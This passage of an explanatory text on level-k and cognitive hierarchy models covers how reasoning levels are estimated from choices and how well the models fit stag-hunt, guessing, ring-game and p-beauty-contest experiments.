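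Bottom is the better choice for the row player only if fewer than about 36% of column players choose Left. With τ at 1.5, the model predicts that about 45% choose Left, since all level-1 column players and half of the level-0 ones do. Even a row player who reasons a hundred steps ahead therefore chooses Middle, and the model predicts that only 7% of row players choose Bottom, all of them at random. The predicted share choosing Bottom rises to 37% when τ is 3, 88% when τ is 5 and over 99% when τ is 10. In a level-k model with the same share of players at each level as when τ is 1.5, everyone from level 3 up also chooses Bottom, which brings the total to 27%. Costa-Gomes and colleagues' subjects picked the equilibrium option about 15% of the time in games with this structure, roughly midway between the 7% and 27% predictions.

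The convergence does not hold in every game. Camerer and colleagues found three games in Stahl and Wilson's 1995 experiment in which no level ever chooses the equilibrium option, although many subjects did. An equilibrium option is a best reply to itself, but this only matters if some lower level chooses it. The model fits these games best when τ is 0, which makes everyone choose at random and gives the equilibrium option a third of the choices. Camerer and colleagues suggest having some level-0 players choose the equilibrium option. If enough of them did, level-1 players would choose it too.

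Adding players can also move the CH model's predictions away from equilibrium. Koriyama and Ozkes proved this for games in which the best reply becomes ever more sensitive to the others' average choice as the group grows. One example is a market where several firms decide how much of the same product to make. If a firm's rivals together make 20 units more than in equilibrium, its best reply is to make 10 units less. A level-1 firm that expects each of 20 rivals to make one unit too much will therefore make 10 units less than in equilibrium, and one with 200 such rivals would want to make 100 less. Output cannot fall below zero, so the second firm would produce nothing.

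### Choosing between two equilibria

Equilibrium theory often allows several outcomes without giving a reason to expect one over another. In Camerer and colleagues' version of the stag hunt, each player chooses H (high) or L (low). L pays a sure amount x, between 0 and 1. H pays 1 if everyone chooses H and 0 otherwise. Everyone choosing H and everyone choosing L are both equilibria, whatever the size of the group.

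With two players, a level-1 player expects the other to choose H half the time. Her expected payoff from H is therefore ½, so she picks H if x is below ½ and L if x is above ½. With three players, she needs both of the others to choose H, which she expects a quarter of the time if they choose at random, so she picks H only if x is below ¼. In both cases, higher-level players make the same choice as level 1, because they expect some of the others to be level-1 players, which makes that choice even more attractive.

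If x is 0.3 and τ is 1.5, the model predicts that 89% of players choose H in a group of two and 89% choose L in a group of three. Two players would both choose H about 79% of the time, but three players would almost never all choose H. In experiments by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, larger groups also reached the worse outcome more often.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that level-0 players choose at random. If level-1 players expected level-0 players to choose H 80% of the time, players in a group of three would still choose H when x is 0.3, because there would be a 64% chance that both of the others chose H. The value of τ matters much less, since everyone above level 0 makes the same choice. For two-player games of this kind, Camerer and colleagues show that the model always favours the option that does better against an opponent equally likely to choose either. Game theorists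 call this the risk-dominant option, and people in experiments tend to choose it even when the other equilibrium would pay everyone more.

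## How are levels of reasoning estimated from choices?

Researchers can't directly observe the numbers that Stahl and Wilson's model and the Camerer–Ho–Chong model depend on, most importantly the share of people at each level, so they have to infer them from choices.

### The mixture likelihood

Suppose each person plays G games, and let P_k(a, g) be the probability that a level-k player picks option a in game g. If a person's mistakes in one game are independent of her mistakes in the others, the probability that a level-k player would produce person i's whole record of choices a_1, a_2, …, a_G is

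L_i(k) = P_k(a_1, 1) × P_k(a_2, 2) × … × P_k(a_G, G).

The researcher doesn't know person i's level, so she weights each of these probabilities by the share of the population at that level:

L_i = f(0)·L_i(0) + f(1)·L_i(1) + f(2)·L_i(2) + …

This is the mixture likelihood of one person's record. The log-likelihood of the whole data set is the sum of ln L_i over everybody. A computer searches for the shares and error rates that bring this sum as close to zero as possible, and those are the estimates. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a particular person is at level k:

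Pr(level k | her record) = f(k)·L_i(k) / L_i.

As an example, take three games with options A, B and C, and suppose that everyone is at level 1 or level 2. Level 1 predicts A, C and B in the three games, and level 2 predicts B, A and B. Everyone follows her level's prediction 80% of the time and picks each of the other two options 10% of the time. Ten people play:

| Choices in the three games | People | Probability if level 1 | Probability if level 2 | Chance she is level 1 |
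|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B | 6 | 0.512 | 0.008 | 99% |
| B, A, B | 3 | 0.008 | 0.512 | 3% |
| A, A, B | 1 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 67% |

If s is the share of level-1 players, the log-likelihood is

6·ln(0.512s + 0.008(1 − s)) + 3·ln(0.008s + 0.512(1 − s)) + ln(0.064).

The log-likelihood is highest, at −14.4, when s is about 0.67. An even split between the levels gives −14.9, which makes the ten records about 60% as probable as they are at the maximum. Ten people are too few to rule out an even split.

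The third game doesn't help tell the levels apart, because both levels predict B. The last person's choices fit both levels equally well, so her 67% chance of being at level 1 comes entirely from the other nine people's choices.

The example fixes the error rate at 20%, but researchers normally estimate it together with the shares. Doing so here would lower it to about 3%, because only one of the 30 choices has to be a mistake.

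### Three kinds of mistake

The example assumes that a player who makes a mistake is equally likely to choose any of the wrong options. Wright and Leyton-Brown use the same rule in their version of the level-k model, with a separate error rate for each level above 0. Their level-2 players act as if level-1 players never make mistakes.

With logit errors, as in Stahl and Wilson's model, players make a mistake less often the more payoff it loses them. In the invented game used earlier to illustrate Stahl and Wilson's types, a level-1 player with a precision of 0.2 picks C, her worst option, 9% of the time. If she made uniform mistakes at the same overall rate, she would pick it about 17% of the time. A choice of C is therefore stronger evidence against level 1 under logit errors than under uniform ones.

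Neither rule works well when there are hundreds of options and many people choose exactly the number that a level predicts. Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) studied such games in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*. A guess one unit away from the best one lost about 1 point out of 300, so a logit player's guesses would spread smoothly around the best number. Costa-Gomes and Crawford therefore used a "spike-logit" rule, in which a person guesses within 0.5 of her type's number with probability 1 − ε and makes a logit error elsewhere in the allowed range with probability ε.

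They could reject a version without the spike for 81 of their 88 subjects. Assuming that subjects made an error less often when it cost them more money improved the fit significantly for only about a third of the subjects. They concluded that many deviations came from errors in reasoning and fewer from lack of effort or motivation.

### Estimating a population or a person

A researcher can estimate one distribution of levels for the whole population, as in the example, or estimate each person's level separately. For one person, the mixture likelihood is highest when all the weight is on the single level that best explains her choices. The population shares are then the fractions of people assigned to each level.

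Estimating the whole population together helps when each person makes only a few choices. If people were estimated separately, the last person in the example would be tied between levels 1 and 2. Anyone who matched a level in all three games would get an estimated error rate of exactly zero, and three choices are far too few to support that. But estimating everyone together makes each person's classification depend on assumptions about everyone else, such as a common error rate.

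Costa-Gomes and Crawford estimated each person separately because they had 16 choices from each. They thought this suited the study of individual reasoning better and was less sensitive to a wrong model, though they expected the two methods to give similar results. Both methods had given similar results on another data set that Costa-Gomes and Crawford studied earlier with Broseta.

### What ordinary games cannot settle

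More data cannot distinguish two rules that predict the same choices, as happens in the beauty contest. When p is 2/3, a level-2 player guesses 22. Another player might rule out guesses above 67, treat the rest as equally likely, expect an average of 33, and also guess 22. Costa-Gomes and Crawford point out that the overlap continues at higher levels. A level-k player guesses 50p^k. A player who rules out dominated guesses for k − 1 rounds and expects the average to be the midpoint of the remaining range guesses p × 100p^(k−1)/2, which equals 50p^k.

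Uniform mistakes are also easy to confuse with level-0 play. Suppose a game has three options, and 70% of players are level-1 players who never make mistakes, while 30% are level-0 players. A third of the level-0 players pick the level-1 option, so it gets 80% of the choices, and each of the other two gets 10%. A population of only level-1 players who err 20% of the time produces the same percentages. The two populations can be told apart only if the data link each choice to a player, because the same level-0 players keep choosing at random from game to game. Over three games, 71% of the first population would match level 1 every time, but only 51% of the second would.

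In the Poisson-CH model, players above level 0 never make mistakes, so any choice that no higher level would make must come from a level-0 player. Ordinary carelessness therefore lowers the estimate of τ. Wright and Leyton-Brown's estimate from their ten data sets had a 99% interval of 0.51 to 0.59, far below the 1.5 that Camerer and colleagues recommend. A τ of 0.55 would put 58% of people at level 0, but many of them were probably reasoning about the other players and making mistakes.

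Estimated levels also depend on how the researcher assumes level-0 players choose. In the 2/3 beauty contest, a player who guesses 22 counts as level 2 if the assumed level-0 average is 50, level 1 if it is 33, and level 3 if it is 75.

### Sixteen guessing games

Costa-Gomes and Crawford designed their experiment so that different rules would predict different guesses. In each of 16 games, two players guess at the same time. Each player has a lower limit of 100 or 300, an upper limit of 500 or 900, and a target of 0.5, 0.7, 1.3 or 1.5. She earns more the closer her guess is to her target times her partner's guess. Subjects met a new partner in each game and got no feedback between games.

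In one game, a player has limits of 300 and 500 and a target of 0.7, and her partner has limits of 100 and 900 and a target of 1.5.

- At level 1, she expects her partner's guess to average 500, the middle of the partner's range, so she guesses 350.
- At level 2, she expects a level-1 partner to guess 1.5 × 400 = 600, so she guesses 420.
- At level 3, she expects a level-2 partner, who thinks she will guess 350, to guess 525. She guesses 367.5.
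- In equilibrium, she guesses 500. The product of the two targets is 1.05, so each full round of best replies raises the guesses by 5% until she reaches her upper limit.

In a similar game, the partner's target is 1.3, so the product of the targets is 0.91 and the player's equilibrium guess falls to her lower limit, 300. Her level-1 guess is still 350, because a level-1 player ignores her partner's target. Any two of the rules that Costa-Gomes and Crawford considered predict different guesses in at least eight of the 16 games.

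Of the 88 subjects, 43 (49%) matched one rule to within 0.5 in at least seven games. Someone picking whole numbers at random between her limits would do this for a given rule less than once in a billion tries. Of these 43, 20 followed level 1, 12 level 2, three level 3 and eight the equilibrium. Costa-Gomes and Crawford argue that the 35 who followed level 1, 2 or 3 understood the games and were trying to earn as much as possible, since the level-k rules assume both. They attribute these subjects' departures from the equilibrium to their beliefs about their partners.

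The other 45 subjects were harder to classify. The next table compares three counts of subjects by type. The first includes only subjects whose type is obvious from their guesses, the second puts every subject in the type with the highest likelihood, and the third drops subjects whose classification failed further tests.

| Rule | Obvious from guesses | Highest likelihood | After further tests |
|---|---|---|---|
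| Level 1 | 20 | 43 | 27 |
| Level 2 | 12 | 20 | 17 |
| Level 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Delete one round of dominated guesses, then treat the rest as equally likely | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Equilibrium | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| Best reply to what subjects actually did | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Unclassified | 45 | 0 | 30 |

Giving every subject a type can misclassify people. The middle column, which does so, has 43 level-1 players, more than twice as many as the first column, but 16 of them fail the tests. Level 1 seems to pick up people whose guesses fit no type well. For ten of the 88 subjects, including six classified as level 1, the best type did not explain their guesses significantly better than random guessing did.

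In their main test, which was new, Costa-Gomes and Crawford treated each subject's 16 guesses as a rule, called a pseudotype, and checked how well it explained everyone else's guesses. If a subject's assigned type were unrelated to her behaviour, about one in eight of the other 87 subjects' pseudotypes should explain her guesses better by luck, so they dropped anyone whose type lost to 12 or more. They also looked for groups of subjects whose guesses resembled each other more than they resembled any rule on the list, since such a group might be following a rule missing from the list. They found five such groups, with 11 people in total.

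The experiment also tested whether people allow for others' mistakes. In these games, Stahl and Wilson's level-2 players, who expect noisy opponents, and their worldly players should both guess between the 2006 version's level-1 and level-2 numbers. Only four of the 88 subjects did this in at least eight games. The results are evidence against the worldly type, but they do not distinguish the level-k model from the CH model, because the payoffs make it best to respond to the median type of partner. For level-2 and level-3 players in the CH model, that is a level-1 player, so they make the same guess as level-2 players in the level-k model.

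The estimated shares of people at each reasoning level describe people who understood the rules well. The experimenters recruited from quantitative courses, and about 20% of the people in the main sessions failed a comprehension test or withdrew before the games began.

### Ring games

In *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, Kneeland (2015) tried to measure how far people reason, without making assumptions about what level-0 players do. Her subjects played four-player ring games, in which each player's payoff depends on her own choice and the next player's. Player 4, whose payoff depends on her own choice and player 1's, has a dominant option.

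Kneeland used a pair of these games that differ only in player 4's payoffs, and the difference changes which option is dominant. Player 3's best reply then changes as well, and so do player 2's and player 1's. Each subject played all four positions in both games, making eight choices in total. A person who is rational but does not expect others to be will choose the dominant option as player 4 in both games. As player 3 she has no reason to respond to a change in somebody else's payoffs, so she makes the same choice in both games. Someone who is rational and believes that others are rational also chooses the equilibrium option as player 3, and so on:

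| Order of rationality | As player 4 | As player 3 | As player 2 | As player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equilibrium | Same in both games | Same in both games | Same in both games |
| 2 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium | Same in both games | Same in both games |
| 3 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium | Equilibrium | Same in both games |
| 4 or higher | Equilibrium | Equilibrium | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |

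The table is based on the assumption that a person of order k ignores changes in the payoffs of players k or more steps away. This holds if people think that irrational players do not react to their own payoffs. The classification would be the same whether irrational players chose at random or always chose the top row. With three options in each position, 6,561 records are possible, and only 40 fit the table exactly.

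Kneeland found that 93% of subjects were rational, 71% at least second-order rational, 44% at least third-order and 22% at least fourth-order. By subtraction, about 22% stopped at the first order, 27% at the second and 22% at the third. The average is about 2.3 steps, higher than most level-k studies report.

Jin (2016), in *Essays on Behavioral and Experimental Game Theory*, suspected that the payoffs in Kneeland's games might have helped subjects choose the equilibrium option. In one of the two games, the equilibrium options of players 1, 2 and 3 also have the largest total payoffs, so a person who adds up each row will choose them. As player 1, 82.5% of Kneeland's subjects chose the equilibrium option in that game, compared with 41.3% in the other. Using a pair of games reduces this problem, because someone who adds up rows makes the same choice in both.

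Jin ran two new pairs of ring games with 192 Berkeley students. In the first pair, the equilibrium options never had the largest totals, and the results were close to Kneeland's, with over 40% of subjects at the third order or higher. In the second pair, some equilibrium options had the lowest totals and included a payoff of zero, and the share at the third order or higher fell to about 10%.

Even after Jin allowed one deviation, 17% of her subjects with the first pair of games and 35% with the second fit no row of the table, although they did choose player 4's dominant option. Kneeland had only one such subject. The method assumes that subjects make the same choice in both games when they are not playing the equilibrium. They did so over 80% of the time in Kneeland's data and less than 60% of the time in Jin's.

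Jin concludes that ring games are reliable as long as the equilibrium options are not the ones with the lowest payoff totals and zero payoffs. The result can also be read less favourably, because a person who believes that the others are probably rational, but is not sure, has a good reason to avoid an option that could pay nothing, and would then look less sophisticated than she is. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2020), in *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games*, object more broadly that the structure of a game may change the order of rationality that people display. Ring games lay out the chain of dependence from player to player, which may prompt people to reason along it. They propose a different class, e-ring games.

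Even a clean estimate of a person's level does not show why she stopped there. In a second experiment, Jin added ring games in which players move one after another, so that some players need several steps of reasoning to find their best reply but do not need to believe that the others reason far. About half of the people who had appeared to be level 2 or level 3 managed these extra steps, so their beliefs about the other players had limited their reasoning. The rest seemed to have reached the limit of their ability.

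### Asking people what they believe

Researchers can also ask people what they expect others to do. In *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, Gill and Rosokha (2026) estimate a distribution of levels from these answers and choices together, and say they know of no earlier study that did. Their game is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. If both defect, each earns 25. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the other player earns 12. If both cooperate, each earns 32, 40 or 48, depending on the version. After every round there is a 75% chance of another, so a match lasts four rounds on average.

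In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, every player above level 0 defects, so researchers cannot infer her level from her choice. Gill and Rosokha therefore had 394 students at Purdue University choose a plan for the whole match from a list of ten. The list included always defecting and tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Each student played 25 matches against changing partners. In the first and last matches, the students also stated what percentage of the others they thought would choose each plan, and they earned more for accurate answers.

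A level-1 player should believe that all ten plans are equally likely and choose the best response. A level-2 player should expect others to choose the plans that are best for a level-1 player, and respond to those. In the version with the lowest reward for cooperation, always defecting is the best choice for both types, so only their beliefs can tell them apart. One student chose to always defect and expected everyone else to do the same, which fits level 2. Another also chose to always defect but expected half of the others to use a plan that punishes each defection twice, which fits neither level.

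People's answers are rarely exact, so Gill and Rosokha allow some error, measured as the proportion of the possible payoff a person gives up. They apply the same tolerance to beliefs and choices. If it is too strict, hardly anyone fits a level, and if it is too loose, most people fit both levels. They choose the tolerance that puts the most people in exactly one level, about 11% in the first match and 12% in the last.

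| | First match | Last match |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Level 2 only | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Fits both | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Fits neither | 30.7% | 34.1% |

The way they chose the tolerance makes the share of people who fitted exactly one level as high as this method allows, but it is still only 35% in the first match and 40% in the last. When they assigned people who fitted both levels to the closer one, the share at level 1 fell from 41.6% in the first match to 28.9% in the last, while the share at level 2 rose from 27.7% to 37.1%. On either count, people moved from level 1 towards level 2 with experience. The researchers did not look for level 3 or above, which they considered implausible with ten plans to compare.

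Cognitive ability also predicted a person's level. Gill and Rosokha measured it with an 11-question test in which people find the missing piece of a visual pattern. Among people who fitted exactly one level, those who scored one standard deviation higher were 9 percentage points more likely to be at level 2. The link remained when Gill and Rosokha changed the tolerance, and when they dropped the tolerance and assigned everyone to the closer level.

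Part of this link may come from how people answered the question about beliefs. In the first match, the most common answer, given by 56 people, centred on exactly 10% for each plan. A level-1 player would answer this way, but so might someone who had no idea what to expect or did not want to think about it. If people with lower test scores gave this answer more often for those reasons, the study would overstate how much ability affects the number of steps people take.

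## How well do the models fit beauty-contest experiments?

In the beauty contest, the level-k and CH models predict different guesses from level 2 upwards, so researchers can use the guesses to test the models against each other as well as against equilibrium.

### What the models predict when p is 2/3

The CH guesses and the two averages below use the population shares for τ = 1.5 and ignore the small effect of a player's own guess on the average.

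| Level | Share of population | Level-k guess | CH guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |
| Average of everyone | | 30.3 | 33.5 |

In the level-k model, guesses approach 0 as the level rises. In the CH model with τ at 1.5, they level off at about 22.3, because high-level players have nearly correct beliefs about the population and so guess about two thirds of its average. Only level-0 players who choose a low number by chance, about 5% of the population, guess below 22.

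### Nagel's students

Nagel ran ten sessions with 15 to 18 students each. The students sat far apart, wrote down their guesses and could add an explanation. Each group played four rounds, with a prize of 20 marks (about $13) per round. Three sessions used a p of 1/2, four used 2/3 and three used 4/3. When p is 4/3, the target is above the average, and there are two equilibria, with everyone guessing 0 or everyone guessing 100.

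In the first round nobody guessed 0 when p was 1/2 or 2/3, and only 6% guessed below 10. Few people guessed a number too high to make sense. When p was 2/3, 10% guessed above 67.

Nagel then checked whether the guesses bunched around the level-k numbers. For the 2/3 sessions, she set an interval around each number, such as 30 to 37 for level 1 and 20 to 25 for level 2. Almost half of the guesses fell in these two intervals, and few fell between them. No more than 10% of players reasoned three or more steps. The bunching was statistically significant for all three values of p, although the guesses did not match the predicted numbers exactly.

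Nagel also considered whether people start from 100 and work down by ruling out numbers that cannot win. When p is 4/3, this reasoning stays at 100, so it cannot produce the clusters she found for that value. Starting from 50 can produce the clusters for all three values of p.

The gap between the clusters is a problem for the CH model. Camerer and colleagues estimate a τ of 1.1 for the 2/3 sessions. At that value the model puts a fifth of the players at level 2 and has them guess 27.5, where Nagel found few guesses. When p is 1/2, the model's level-2 players guess about 18, which again falls between her clusters at 11 to 15 and 21 to 30. Level-2 players in the level-k model guess 22.2 when p is 2/3 and 12.5 when p is 1/2, and both guesses fall inside the clusters.

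The CH model does better on averages. The next table shows its predictions for the other two contests, using the τ of 1.1 from the 2/3 sessions.

| p | Players | Average first-round guess | CH prediction with τ at 1.1 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 48 | 27.1 | 31 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 67 | 36.7 | 37 (fitted) | 0 |
| 4/3 | 51 | 60.1 | 65 | 0 or 100 |

The two real predictions are off by four or five points, while the nearest equilibrium is off by 27 and 40.

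Many of the students also guessed well. The best guess in the 2/3 sessions, given everyone else's guesses, was about 25, and about a quarter of the students were in the level-2 cluster, close to that number.

### Thousands of newspaper readers

Laboratory subjects are mostly students with a few minutes to think and a small prize on offer. In 1997, three publications ran the 2/3 contest for their readers, who had at least a week to answer. The economist Richard Thaler ran it in the *Financial Times* for a prize of two business-class flights to New York or Chicago. The Spanish business daily *Expansión* offered about $800, and the German science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* about $600. *One, Two, (Three), Infinity* (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) analysed about 7,900 entries together with 14 smaller experiments.

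The averages were 18.9 in the *Financial Times*, 25.5 in *Expansión* and 22.1 in *Spektrum*, so the winning numbers lay between 13 and 17. The most popular choices in all three contests were 33, 22 and the equilibrium, which was 0 or 1 depending on the rules. Between 22 and the equilibrium there was only a weak peak at 15, and no one who commented had stopped after four steps. People who went past the second or third step seemed to see where the process led and go straight to the equilibrium.

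To measure these groups, Nagel and colleagues fitted a mixture of bell curves, one for each cluster, plus a flat distribution for level 0. They fixed the centre of the equilibrium cluster at 1 and let the data choose the others. In the newspaper data the centres came out at 33.5, 22.9 and 13.5, close to the level-k guesses of 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8. The centres were similar in other groups of players, but the shares were not:

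| Group | Players | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in a laboratory | 86 | 34% | 38% | 18% | 10% | 0% |
| Newspaper readers | 7,889 | 27% | 11% | 23% | 12% | 27% |
| Economists and game-theory students | 146 | 11% | 17% | 10% | 8% | 55% |

Neither model predicts that more than a quarter of the readers will be near equilibrium. In the CH model, no player reaches equilibrium by reasoning, because every player above level 0 believes that some of the others guess at random. In the level-k model, a player gets close only after many steps, so such players should be rarer than those who take four steps.

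Nagel and colleagues drew 50 at random from the *Spektrum* readers whose comments described the full chain of reasoning down to 0. Of these, 21 chose a number from 0 to 1. The other 29 chose higher numbers because they doubted that everyone would follow the chain, though most stayed below 10. The 50 readers' average guess was 6, below the winning number of 14.7, so even readers who knew the equilibrium overestimated, on average, how far the others would go.

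Readers who collected evidence about other people did better. Twenty-one *Spektrum* entrants reported trying the contest on friends, relatives or school classes first. Half of them chose a number between 12 and 17, compared with 14% of all entrants. One reader ran his own contest on the internet with 150 people and got a winning number of 14.81. He submitted 14.2 and narrowly missed the prize.

Newspaper contests give the experimenter little control. Some readers sent several entries, and one *Expansión* reader emailed friends asking them to enter 100, apparently to push up the average and win with a high number. The *Financial Times* rules gave an example in which 20 won, which may explain why few of its readers guessed above 50. When Nagel and colleagues left out all guesses above 50, they could not tell the *Financial Times* and *Spektrum* distributions apart.

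### One number for 24 data sets

Camerer and colleagues estimated τ separately for 24 sets of beauty-contest guesses, including the newspaper entries. The estimates range from 0 to 4.9. In their introduction they give 1.61 as the median, but this is the mean, and the median is 1.30. About half of the confidence intervals include their all-purpose value of 1.5.

They chose each τ to bring the model's average as close as possible to the observed average, so it is unsurprising that the two differ by more than 0.6 in only two of the 24 sets. A better test is whether the same τ also accurately predicts the standard deviation of the guesses and the most common guess.

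| Data set | Players | Average | τ | Spread: actual, predicted | Most common guess: actual, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German students | 66 | 37.2 | 1.1 | 20.0, 19.4 | 25, 34 |
| Chief executives | 20 | 37.9 | 1.0 | 18.8, 20.2 | 33, 34 |
| US high-school students | 52 | 32.5 | 1.6 | 18.6, 16.3 | 33, 34 |
| Contest with p = 1/2 | 48 | 26.7 | 1.5 | 19.9, 19.1 | 25, 25 |
| Portfolio managers | 26 | 24.3 | 2.8 | 16.1, 11.4 | 22, 26 |
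| Newspaper readers | 7,884 | 23.0 | 3.0 | 20.2, 10.6 | 1, 24 |
| Game theorists | 136 | 19.1 | 3.7 | 21.8, 9.2 | 0, 16 |

Across all 24 sets, the correlation between the actual and predicted spread is 0.72. In 12 of the 23 sets for which Camerer and colleagues report the most common guess, the model's prediction is within five points of it. This is a fair result for a model with one parameter, and the fit is best for ordinary groups with a τ between 1 and 2.

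The model fits worst where many people know the equilibrium. With τ at 3, it predicts that 5% of newspaper readers guess at random and everyone else guesses between about 16 and 33. The actual average was 23, but in the data a large group guessing near 0 offset another large group guessing 33 or higher. A τ of 3 therefore doesn't mean that the typical reader took three steps of reasoning.

An estimate near zero can mislead in the same way. In one contest the target was 0.7 times the sum of the average and 18, which makes the equilibrium 42 and the level-1 guess 47.6. The average guess was 49.5, so close to 50 that the fitted τ is only 0.2, which would put 82% of the players at level 0. But random guesses would have a spread of about 29, and the actual spread was 7.7. The most common guess was 48. Most of these players probably took at least one step, and the fitted τ is low because that step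 barely moved their guesses away from 50.

The highest estimate, 4.9, comes from only 14 people who were playing for unusually high stakes, in a game with an equilibrium of 72.

### When p is above 1

Two of the lowest estimates come from experiments in *Iterated Dominance and Iterated Best Response in Experimental "p-Beauty Contests"* (Ho, Camerer and Weigelt, 1998). The groups had three or seven players, and p was 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 or 1.3. When p was above 1, players chose numbers from 100 to 200, and the only equilibrium was for everyone to choose 200.

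A level-1 player should guess 165 when p is 1.1 and 195 when p is 1.3. With τ at 1.5, the CH model predicts averages of about 167 and 187. Groups of seven actually averaged 152.1 and 150.0, which is what random guessing would produce, and the estimated values of τ are 0.1 and 0, respectively. Camerer and colleagues suggest that people had trouble seeing that they should choose very large numbers, although they learned quickly when they played again.

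The failure does not occur in all contests with p above 1. In Nagel's 4/3 sessions, which are not among the 24 data sets, the median guess was 66, close to the level-1 guess of 67. A τ of about 0.7 would reproduce her average of 60. That τ is low, but her students clearly responded to the multiplier.

### Two players

In a two-person contest, a player who chooses 0 cannot lose, so both the level-k and CH models predict that every player above level 0 will choose 0. In the CH model with τ = 1.5, that is 78% of players.

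Grosskopf and Nagel (2007), in *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior?*, gave this game to 132 first-year students in Barcelona with no training in game theory. Only 13, about 10%, chose 0 in the first round, and 28 chose a number above 50. Economists at conferences also chose numbers well above 0 in an earlier study by the same researchers.

The result also matters for larger contests, where a player who knows the equilibrium may avoid it because she doubts that the others do. In a pair, such doubts give no reason to choose anything but 0. Grosskopf and Nagel found no significant difference between first-round guesses in pairs and in larger groups, and concluded that most people's own reasoning is limited in both. However, the newspaper comments show that some readers knew the equilibrium and chose to avoid it.

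Camerer and colleagues also ran two- and three-person contests, with 24 people in each. At Caltech, a highly selective university, the two-person average was 21.7 and the most common guess was 0, which the model reproduces well with a τ of 0.8. At a nearby community college, the two-person average was 54.2 and the best-fitting τ is 0. For Caltech students, τ is 3.0 in groups of 17 to 25, 1.8 in groups of three and 0.8 in pairs. This pattern is odd if τ measures only how far people can reason, because the two-person contest takes the least reasoning to solve.

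### Are the guesses really best replies?

Grosskopf and Nagel's students seem to have been trying to hit the target, which is not the same as trying to win. Breitmoser (2012), in *Strategic reasoning in p-beauty contests*, argues that researchers make the same mistake when they interpret larger contests. He shows that guessing the expected target is not generally a best reply, even with more than two players, and that strict best replies do not produce the usual sequence of 50p, 50p² and so on.

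The reason is that the prize goes to whoever is closest to the target, however far away that is. Suppose a level-2 player in a large group expects everyone else to guess exactly 33.3. The target will then be about 22.2, and any guess between 11.1 and 33.3 will be closer to it than theirs. All of these guesses win the whole prize, so nothing in the level-k model itself singles out 22. (The CH model does single out a number in large groups, because some level-0 player will usually land near the target and she has to get closer.)

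In small groups, even a level-1 player's best guess changes. Against two opponents who guess at random, a guess of about 26 is most likely to win, and does so 72% of the time. The expected target, allowing for the player's own effect on the average, is about 29, and guessing it wins 71% of the time. Guessing 33 wins 67% of the time. Aiming at the target instead of guessing 26 lowers the chance of winning by only about one percentage point, so it is unlikely to show up in the data as a mistake. But a researcher who saw a guess of 26 would not recognise it as a perfect level-1 reply.

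Breitmoser then compared two statistical models on six data sets, a mixture of level-k types and a mixture of two theories of noisy play. In the first theory, quantal response equilibrium (QRE), players respond noisily and know that the others do too. In the second, noisy introspection, a player thinks through what others will do, and what they expect others to do, with more noise at each further layer. The mixture of noisy theories described the guesses better in all six data sets. In an earlier working paper (2010), Breitmoser also found that the iterated-reasoning model fit considerably worse when he modelled the best replies exactly, and that equilibrium types then dominated the population.

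Costa-Gomes and Crawford had already argued the opposite in 2006. They thought Nagel's data resembled neither equilibrium with random error nor QRE, because the spikes follow 50p^k as p changes, and noise alone should not produce such precise numbers. Their own guessing games also avoid Breitmoser's objection, because players earned more the closer they came to the target, so the best reply was to aim at the expected target. Many subjects matched a level-k rule almost exactly.

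The evidence is easiest to reconcile if many people work out where the target will be, in one or two steps of reasoning, and then aim for it. The clusters of choices would then reflect real steps of reasoning, but people in winner-take-all contests would not be choosing the exact best replies that the models assume. This would also explain why people choose about the same numbers in a pair as in a group.

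### What happens when people play again

The guesses discussed so far come from people's first attempt. When a group plays again, its guesses move towards equilibrium. In Nagel's four sessions with p = 2/3, the average guess fell from between 33 and 40 in the first round to between 3 and 17 in the fourth. When p was 4/3, guesses rose instead, and 68% of players chose 100 in the last round.

Guesses fell from round to round mainly because the starting point for players' reasoning kept falling. To test whether players were learning to reason further ahead, Nagel replaced the starting point of 50 with the previous round's average, which every player had seen on the blackboard. If that average was 30, a one-step guess is 20 and a two-step guess is 13. The most common guess was about two steps below the previous average in every round, and the share of players making it rose from 31% in the second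 round to 48% in the fourth. Few players went further than three steps.

Nagel thinks a simpler process explains the changes better. A player compares her guess, as a proportion of the previous average, with the proportion that would have won. If her proportion was too high, she lowers it next time, and if it was too low, she raises it. About 73% of the changes by players who had just lost went in the direction this theory predicts.

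The level-k and CH models don't explain why guesses change between rounds. A player with a fixed level who always assumes that level-0 players average 50 would guess the same number in every round. Economists therefore apply the models to first-round play and use theories of learning for later rounds.

Feedback does most of the work in pairs. Grosskopf and Nagel had pairs of students play ten rounds together and varied what they learned after each one:

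| What players learned after each round | Players | Chose 0 in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The other player's guess and the result | 34 | 74% |
| Only whether they had won | 46 | 26% |
| Nothing | 52 | 25% |

Even the players who reached 0 may not have understood why it was right. When those with full feedback moved to a larger group, most raised their guesses, which is sensible if they expected some of the newcomers to guess high. But other students who played in a large group first and then in pairs also raised their guesses, although 0 cannot lose in a pair. Grosskopf and Nagel conclude that people mostly adapted to what they saw.

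Feedback may matter less in larger groups. Grosskopf and Nagel cite an experiment by Weber (2003) in which guesses fell from round to round although players received no feedback between rounds, perhaps because thinking about the same game again was enough to lower their guesses.

### Contests in which players also care about the facts

Keynes's investors want to predict each other, but they also care about what a company is worth. Shapiro, Shi and Zillante (2009), in *Robustness of Level-k Reasoning in Generalized Beauty Contest Games*, built a game with both motives, adapted from a model by the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin. Each player chooses a number a and earns

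2000 − (1 − r)(a − θ)² − r(a − λm)²

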